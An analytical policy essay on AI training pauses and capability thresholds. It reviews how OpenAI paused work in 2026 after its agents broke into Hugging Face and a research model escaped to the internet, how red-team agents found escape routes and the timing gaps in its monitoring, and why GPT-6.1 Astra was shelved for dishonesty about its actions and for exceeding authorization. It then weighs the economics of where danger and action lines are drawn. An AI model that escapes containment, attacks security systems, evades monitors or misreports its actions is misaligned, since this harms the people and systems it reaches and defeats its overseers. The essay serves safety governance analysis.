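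After its agents broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
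|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Varied by project | New controls and a review of each project |
| August 7 | Finding that Astra might be Critical | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Much of it still paused on August 18 | Moving each project to a secure environment |
| Disclosed August 18 | The break-in and the Astra finding | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger containment, wider monitoring and alignment work |
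| Disclosed August 18 | The same concerns | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least ten days, until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Formal designation of Astra as Critical | No further training; access to advanced cyber features limited | Rollout began September 3 | OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient |
| September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Attempts to break containment, repairs and better monitoring |
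| Late September | Poor alignment results for GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's planned release | Canceled | Further training planned on the same base model |

OpenAI gave the length of the summer training pause but not its start date, and its explanations of the cause differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen the company's training infrastructure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune adds that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold.

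OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, and the designation did not start a new halt. OpenAI announced the designation together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

### What the August restart rested on

The changes to containment were mostly ordinary security engineering on a large scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter limits on internet access, and continuous tests of the company's defenses. OpenAI wanted to ensure that a single security failure would not let a model reach the internet or another internal network. Projects resumed as staff moved them to environments that met the new standard, starting with safety and alignment research.

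OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the break-in, the company had concentrated on the uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run that used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it required monitoring of every use with tools.

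Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if both targets are met, an agent could continue for about an hour after the concern is flagged. That may be soon enough to stop a long series of small violations, but not an irreversible action that takes ten minutes.

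OpenAI was less specific about how much evidence of alignment it needed. In August it said the largest run would wait while smaller training runs and tests provided "more evidence of alignment". When the run restarted, OpenAI said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It published more about the case for releasing Astra than for restarting that run.

OpenAI based one of its tests for Astra on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected its action.

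These are impressive improvements, but they are typical-case evidence. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. If there were 200, seeing no attempts would be consistent with a true attempt rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The rate could be even higher if Astra recognized some of the tests. The incident-based test covers a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about, and Astra might fail in other ways.

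Some results depended openly on other safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitors have to catch the rest. This may be adequate for a product with several layers of protection, but under a worst-case requirement the developer would still have to prove that the layers could not all fail together.

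### The September failure and the second restart

Twenty-three days after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI reported that it contained the problem, so the incident does not show that the August safeguards were useless. But the company had restarted without evidence strong enough to rule out another escape.

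During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape OpenAI's restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI configured its own services. Some agents reached the live internet, and some communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

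One flaw was in a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tool's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but had not released a new version. A review limited to known vulnerabilities would have missed the flaw, which illustrates why a standard based on known routes to harm is easier to meet than one that covers every route.

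OpenAI's conclusion was also limited. The company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. An agent might still find a difficult route, or one that the monitors noticed too late.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

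In its November description of training and deployment, OpenAI said that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before wider release. Containment matters most during research, and alignment becomes more important as the model gains more access. Under this approach, research can continue before anyone has established that a model is aligned. A worst-case rule covering training would forbid that research unless the containment itself met the worst-case standard.

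### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

While its training pause was still in effect, OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for different reasons. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more likely to go beyond what users had authorized, including by using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes her explanation and the company's statement that it had not paused this model's training.

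The decision did not stop development of the underlying system. OpenAI hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and create later GPT-6 models from it. Sam Altman called the cancellation a normal product decision, since the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz still considered the cancellation good news, partly because OpenAI made its reasons public.

The results also show that one model's record guarantees little about the next. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet and reported that it stayed within its authorized scope much more reliably than its predecessor. The next version did worse on honesty and authorization. A developer can use an earlier model's results to decide what to test, but it needs new evidence about each successor.

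### What the pauses cost and whether rivals slowed

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a dollar figure. The clearest number it gave is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computation models use when they run, including when they produce attempts for training. If monitored inference used 40 percent of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would add about 8 percent to the total. OpenAI has not published the actual share, and the overhead varies substantially between projects.

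The safeguards can also slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops, as Axios explains in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI saw its pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposed shared limits on capabilities. How much the pause weakened OpenAI's position depends on what its rivals did during it, and there is little evidence about that. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kinds of behavior that might require such a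 pause. Axios concluded that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

Anthropic may have been pausing some of its own training when it gave that response, since it disclosed its summer pause less than two weeks later. But it attributed that pause to problems in its own systems, so the pause does not show that OpenAI's decision led Anthropic to slow down.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its next most capable models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining in November, though it had released another model that month. Axios reports that all the frontier companies signed a letter supporting "pacing", but this does not establish that any of them trained their models more slowly.

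### Safety cases before training

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs. They cover how developers train a model to be aligned, contain it and monitor it. The company had begun applying them but expected them to change.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the technical measures. Developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that models cannot alter, and measure whether models recognize tests. If recognition passes a set threshold, the run should not proceed. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides what it is doing.

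After the training team writes the safety case, another team member writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the case and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

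This is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations under the 2025 framework. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one will notice it and veto the run is 87.5 percent. If they all rely on the same mistaken test, the chance could be as low as 50 percent. The dissenting report may help by giving them a second view of the evidence, although its writer also works for OpenAI.

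The guidelines would also hold the people in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This gives them a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, but it might also discourage them from reporting problems if their managers treat every incident as a failure.

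An approved run may still have to pause. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training should pause automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause every related run if a newly discovered weakness could invalidate the safety case. Staff should be able to trace how a misaligned model's output was used, for example as training data or to grade another model.

A board committee and auditors would have the access they need to check the case, and OpenAI would publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. These measures would make it easier to find out later why a run went wrong, but they would not require an outside organization to approve the run beforehand. OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether the evidence was good enough.

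### Whether the rule made OpenAI stop

OpenAI's response to the August finding is the best evidence that a conditional rule can constrain a company. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and did not wait to confirm them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI told the White House about the delay. OpenAI did not invoke the exception for less careful rivals in its three posts about Astra.

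But OpenAI paused only the Astra work that failed to meet the new controls. Some training and evaluations that met them continued. This may have complied with the framework if the new controls were the safeguards that OpenAI had to specify. If so, the company could write the standard and immediately resume any work that met it. The three posts describe many controls, but none sets out a complete Critical standard that outsiders could compare with the one for High models.

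The other stops are weaker evidence about the rule. The July and September restrictions followed security failures, and OpenAI might have imposed them even without a published framework. A company whose agents have broken into another company's systems has legal and commercial reasons to prevent a repeat. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment results, not because it crossed a new capability threshold.

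The pauses also ended because engineers could meet the conditions for restarting by isolating projects, repairing flaws, extending monitoring and running more tests. If the framework had required worst-case alignment assurance on August 7, these steps would not have been enough, and the September escape would have been further evidence against restarting. OpenAI would have had to keep the work stopped, weaken the rule or find a way to provide that assurance, which nobody currently has.

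So the rule probably did constrain OpenAI in August, but the company could meet the standard within weeks. The episode does not show what OpenAI would do if it could not meet the standard at all. The stops were also too short to test whether it would accept losing a large lead, since the leading American companies are often a few months apart. Anthropic faced a harder version of that choice when it expected that meeting its higher security requirements would take years, and it removed them.

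Attainable standards can still slow development considerably if developers have to stop often. OpenAI's two main training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI had to stop the same work for that long every three months, the work would be paused more than a quarter of the time. The pauses would get longer if each generation of models found weaknesses that the previous one missed, even if the written standard never became stricter.

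## How the prospect of a halt affects where the line is placed

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the thresholds that would restrict their own work. A developer that expects a long halt at the line has a reason to want it further away, while someone who wants a halt has a reason to want it closer. These reasons can justify moving the point at which a rule applies, but they are not evidence of when systems become dangerous.

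### Danger lines and action lines

A danger line is the level of capability at which the risk from a system becomes unacceptable. An action line is the level at which a rule starts to apply. Suppose a bridge would collapse under a 40-ton truck, and the county posts a limit of 25 tons because drivers misjudge their loads and engineers are not certain of the 40-ton figure. The danger line is 40 tons and the action line is 25. If the only other route to the hospital takes an hour, the county might reasonably raise the posted limit to 30 tons, but the danger line would still be 40 because the detour does not affect the bridge's strength.

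"Unacceptable" is an awkward word here because the risk people accept depends on what they get in return, so it helps to fix the tolerated risk first. If people will tolerate a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the danger line is the capability at which the chance passes 1 percent, and its position depends only on the systems and the world around them. Someone who learns that a halt would last nine years instead of one may decide to tolerate 2 percent. That is a legitimate choice about values, but the length of a halt is not evidence about how dangerous any system is.

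A nine-year halt would cost a company about as much whether its model was harmless or planning a takeover, so the cost is little evidence of where the danger line is. If anything, a high cost is a slight reason for more caution, since the models a company would lose most by halting are usually its most capable.

The action line should be below the danger line when tests are infrequent or inaccurate, which is why Anthropic's first policy aimed for a warning at a sixth of the dangerous level. It may need to be above the danger line if stopping would do more harm than the risk it prevents, for example by letting a reckless rival take the lead.

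Holden Karnofsky helped METR design the first scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to keep companies from imposing significant risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. To prevent the risk, the line has to come before the danger does, but it may not be possible to persuade governments until the danger is obvious.

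### What a later line saves

Suppose legislators are choosing between a line that the leading developer will reach in one year and a line it will reach in four. If h is the yearly rate at which a method for worst-case assurance arrives and c is the number of years to the line, the expected halt is exp(−hc)/h years. At h = 0.1, moving the line from year 1 to year 4 shortens the expected halt by about 2.35 years, from 9.05 to 6.70. At h = 0.5, the same move shortens it by 0.94 years, from 1.21 to 0.27.

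The later line also lets developers build systems that the earlier one would have stopped, and one of those systems might cause a catastrophe. Let r be the added probability of catastrophe, and let K be the number of years of halt that would be as bad as a catastrophe. The earlier line is better if rK is greater than the number of years the later line saves. If r is 2 percent, K has to be more than about 117 years at h = 0.1, or 47 years at h = 0.5.

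Carlsmith's comparison of delay with risk suggests some values for K. If a year of delay is as bad as a 0.75 percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe, then a catastrophe is as bad as about 133 years of delay (1/0.0075). The table gives the added risk at which the two lines are equally good.

| Cost of a year's delay, as a chance of catastrophe | K | Break-even added risk, h = 0.1 | Break-even added risk, h = 0.5 |
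|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points, Bostrom's death rate | 40 years | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.75 points, Carlsmith's death rate | 133 years | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 points, other existential catastrophes | 1,000 years | 0.23% | 0.09% |

At an added risk of 2 percent, someone who uses Bostrom's death rate should choose the later line whether research is fast or slow. Someone who uses either of the other values should choose the earlier line in both cases. They disagree about how much harm a year of delay would cause, and no test of a model could settle that.

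The value of r depends on where the danger line is. If the danger line is far beyond both action lines, r is close to zero and choosing the later line has almost no downside. If it falls between them, r could be much more than 2 percent. A company that prefers the later line may be tempted to argue that r is small, but it needs evidence about its systems to support that claim.

### Why pessimists might want an early line

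An early line lengthens the halt more when researchers are less likely to find a method soon. This is why moving the line three years later shortened the halt by 2.35 years at the slower rate of research but by only 0.94 years at the faster one. Optimists expect a method to arrive during those three years or shortly afterward, so they lose little by drawing the line early.

This effect is limited, however, because the later line postpones the halt by three years and so cannot shorten the expected halt by more than that. At h = 0.01, the expected halt is about 99 years with the earlier line and 96 with the later one, a difference of 2.9 years. If the later line adds a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe is worse than 150 years of halt, the earlier line is better even for someone who expects no method at all.

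The calculation includes the delay to systems beyond the later line, but it leaves out the loss of the systems between the two lines if the earlier one is chosen. That loss has no such limit. Doctors and scientists could use those systems throughout a halt at the later line, but a halt at the earlier line would make them wait for the method, which could take a century at h = 0.01. A pessimist who expects the intermediate systems to be useful and fairly safe has a good reason to prefer the later line.

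But someone who thinks alignment is very hard will probably also think each new generation of systems is more likely to be misaligned, which raises r. Waiting is also less likely to solve the problem when h is lower. The chance that a method arrives between year 1 and year 4 is 47 percent at h = 0.5, but only 23 percent at h = 0.1.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He does not think developers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He thinks a pause would buy time and show China that the United States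 was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

Starting a halt early can backfire if political support runs out. If voters will tolerate only five years, a halt that begins in year 1 ends in year 6, perhaps before developers could have built anything dangerous. Lifland's plan depends on using the early years to reach a lasting agreement.

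The disadvantage of drawing the line early also depends on how quickly rivals would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and copy techniques that American companies have already proven. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy, so the United States might keep more of its lead than people expect. This reduces the disadvantage of a modest slowdown, but helps much less with a nine-year halt, which would last longer than even the larger gap.

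### Moving the line or weakening the standard

One way to avoid a halt is to set the line beyond any system that developers expect to build soon. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress comes close to this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

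Fifty casualties is a low threshold for harm, but "imminent" is a demanding condition. A model that might be hiding its aims would stay on the market until someone could show that the danger was close, which existing tests do poorly. The wording mirrors California's existing laws, so it may not reflect a wish to avoid a halt, but its effect on misalignment would be similar whatever the motive.

People who want a halt can draw the line low. MIRI, for example, openly proposes a limit on training runs that many existing models exceed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", so how soon the ban would affect anyone depends on who decides that a system is beyond control. A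 permanent ban also has no condition for lifting it, so people can argue only about where to draw the line.

Some supporters of a halt have concerns other than alignment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. William Lawrence, a newly elected member of Congress, campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. Jobs, electricity prices and the concentration of power are legitimate reasons to support a low action line, but they don't justify claiming that today's models have passed the danger line.

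A company can also leave the line where it is and require less once a model crosses it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it turned its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped its promise to stop. Readers can see what Anthropic gave up by comparing the two versions of the policy. Changes in how a company judges its models are harder to see.

### Judging that a system has not crossed

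If the line and the standard both stay in place, a developer can still avoid a halt by concluding that its system is below the line. Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, says that under the company's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. He thought this could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

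He was well placed to notice such pressure because he advised on how to apply the policy. But he was also assessing decisions that he and his colleagues had helped make, and he cited the pressure as one reason to remove the commitment. Outsiders cannot independently check either part of his account.

A series of reasonable judgments about whether a model has crossed the line can still lean in one direction. Suppose evaluators declare a crossing if its probability is above F/(F + M), where F is the harm from declaring a crossing that has not happened and M is the harm from missing one that has. If the harms are equal, the cutoff is 50 percent. If a declaration would halt the company, making F nine times M, the cutoff rises to 90 percent. Evaluators would then treat a model with an 80 percent chance of having crossed as below the line, although nobody had altered a test result or changed their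 mind about the model.

Treating a model as below the line to avoid a halt might be the right decision if a halt would really cause such large losses. But reporting that decision as a finding that the model lacks the capability misleads readers, who will think the evidence pointed that way. A worst-case requirement makes this problem worse than most rules do, because the losses from a halt with no known end would be very large.

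A public dispute over crossing a risk threshold began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. The group claimed that a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. By then, California's Senate Bill 53 required large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

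OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

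Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

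OpenAI admitted that the model had crossed the line it could measure, but avoided the extra safeguards by relying on a condition it could measure only indirectly. It also published its interpretation of the framework together with the model, when that interpretation already affected a product. The dispute does not show that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Its reading may be what the framework's writers intended, and the requirement would have delayed a release rather than stopped all development.

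In February, OpenAI considered it enough that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. But in August it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. When the available tests are weak, a developer can often truthfully say both that a model did not demonstrate a capability and that the capability cannot be ruled out. Whether the model counts as crossing the line then depends more on which standard the developer applies than on the test results.

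### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, OpenAI published two principles by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The first would limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, though the limit could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

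The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because Altman and Brockman think people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. So worst-case alignment assurance would not be enough to lift the limits. The safeguards in the second principle need only be "sufficient", which is a much weaker standard than worst-case assurance.

They suggest perplexity as the main measure of capability, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking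 results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes a first limit that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other systems check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He does not give a value for the limit.

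This would be an action line based on extrapolation. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so perplexity cannot be used to locate the danger line. It could still make it harder to dispute that a model has crossed the action line, because a developer can calculate perplexity before turning the model into a product, and "below 0.70" is less open to interpretation than "long-range autonomy".

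Perplexity also has serious weaknesses as a line, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer that stopped at the perplexity limit could keep making its model more powerful through reinforcement learning. The other evaluations that Altman and Brockman mention might detect this, but they would require the judgment calls that a single number was supposed to avoid.

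Developers also train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Infocom, drawing on TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would need a common test set that no developer had trained on.

No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove 55 percent. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring large gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits could allow larger and larger jumps.

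Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes someone at METR who is unsure whether perplexity is the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to have come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect those efficiency gains, which a cap on computing power would not account for.

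Altman and Brockman would focus the first threshold on monitorability, which is how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. This is a more modest goal than alignment, since a misaligned model could pass if its monitors would expose it. Researchers can also measure progress on it, for example by planting known misbehavior and counting how often monitors detect it.

Even so, the condition may get harder to meet as developers approach the line. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking alignment to work less well at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models to recognize tests more often. A developer could do well on monitorability below the line and still have little assurance about the first model beyond it.

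Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already written in *The AI policy window is open* (2026) that if developers cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, meeting the bars should come first. But the November proposal does not specify how high the bars should be, who would judge whether a developer had met them, or how to enforce the limits. Those decisions would determine whether the limits ever caused a halt.

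Applying the same limits to every leading developer would at least reduce the pressure to set them too late. Altman and Brockman complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If all leading developers had to stop at the same point, each would lose less by accepting an early limit.

### Amodei's proposed law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that developers cannot reduce risk to zero, but argues that the right choices can make it "very small". His proposed law would let the government block releases, internal use and training that present an unacceptable risk. The government would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

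Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds above which the law required stronger safety and security, and he suggests no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The agency could change the thresholds as evidence arrived, without waiting for Congress. But it would also face pressure from everyone who wanted different thresholds, and Amodei's standard of unacceptable risk would give it wide discretion.

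Dario Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decided, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It could still use the model for safety work. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) explains that the delay would give researchers time to run safety tests and improve security.

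A short stop of known length gives a company much less reason to deny that it has crossed the line. In the cutoff calculation above, F would be the loss from a few months' delay instead of from an indefinite halt. However, the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might try to avoid it by making many small improvements.

Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day version that Anthropic plans to try would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or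 three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians of very wide distributions.

A rule that demands little of developers therefore avoids much of the pressure over where to draw the line, but it also gains little time. Lifland supports the waiting period and would make it longer. He disagrees with Amodei about capability thresholds and prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Inspectors could enforce such a cap without deciding whether a particular model was dangerous. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland doubts that anyone can block individual models without making contested judgment calls, but he still thinks the government should have the power to block them.

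*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes, from a pause, which Leicht thinks risks resuming later in a worse position. The exact placement of the line would matter less under a rule that slowed developers gradually than under one that stopped them completely. But Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack measures that its supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that may never appear.

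### Independent judges and lines fixed in advance

Someone other than the developer could decide whether a system has crossed the line. In Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator might still worry about losing the next contract after an unfavorable one. A regulator could remove this worry by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers.

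Independent evaluators also need enough access to find out what a model can do. Mowshowitz welcomes the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators, but says the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that any requirements for risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its own use.

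Even an official with no financial interest might demand more evidence than the tests can provide if declaring that a model had crossed the line would stop the whole industry. It would help to have evaluators estimate the probability that a model has a capability, and other officials decide whether that probability is high enough to justify a halt. The consequences of a halt would then affect only the second decision, as they should. Anthropic's draft partly separates these roles by having evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. But evaluators would report only risks they already considered imminent, so the officials might never learn of an 80 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability.

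Another remedy is to set the line before anyone knows the test results, as medical researchers do when they register the main outcome of a trial in advance. Besides naming a threshold such as "long-range autonomy", the developer would have to state which tests it will use, which scores count as crossing, how hard testers will try to bring out the model's abilities, and what happens if the results are unclear. Counting unclear results as a crossing would stop some harmless systems, but counting them as a pass would let through any dangerous system that the tests could not assess.

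Karnofsky's experience is a reason not to make such lines permanent. He now thinks binding commitments about the future are harder to get right than he expected, and that a bad one can distort a company's work for years. Regulators could allow revisions but apply any loosening only to models whose testing has not begun. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have made its February revision before any model reached the higher thresholds, but OpenAI would have had to settle what its autonomy condition meant before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex.
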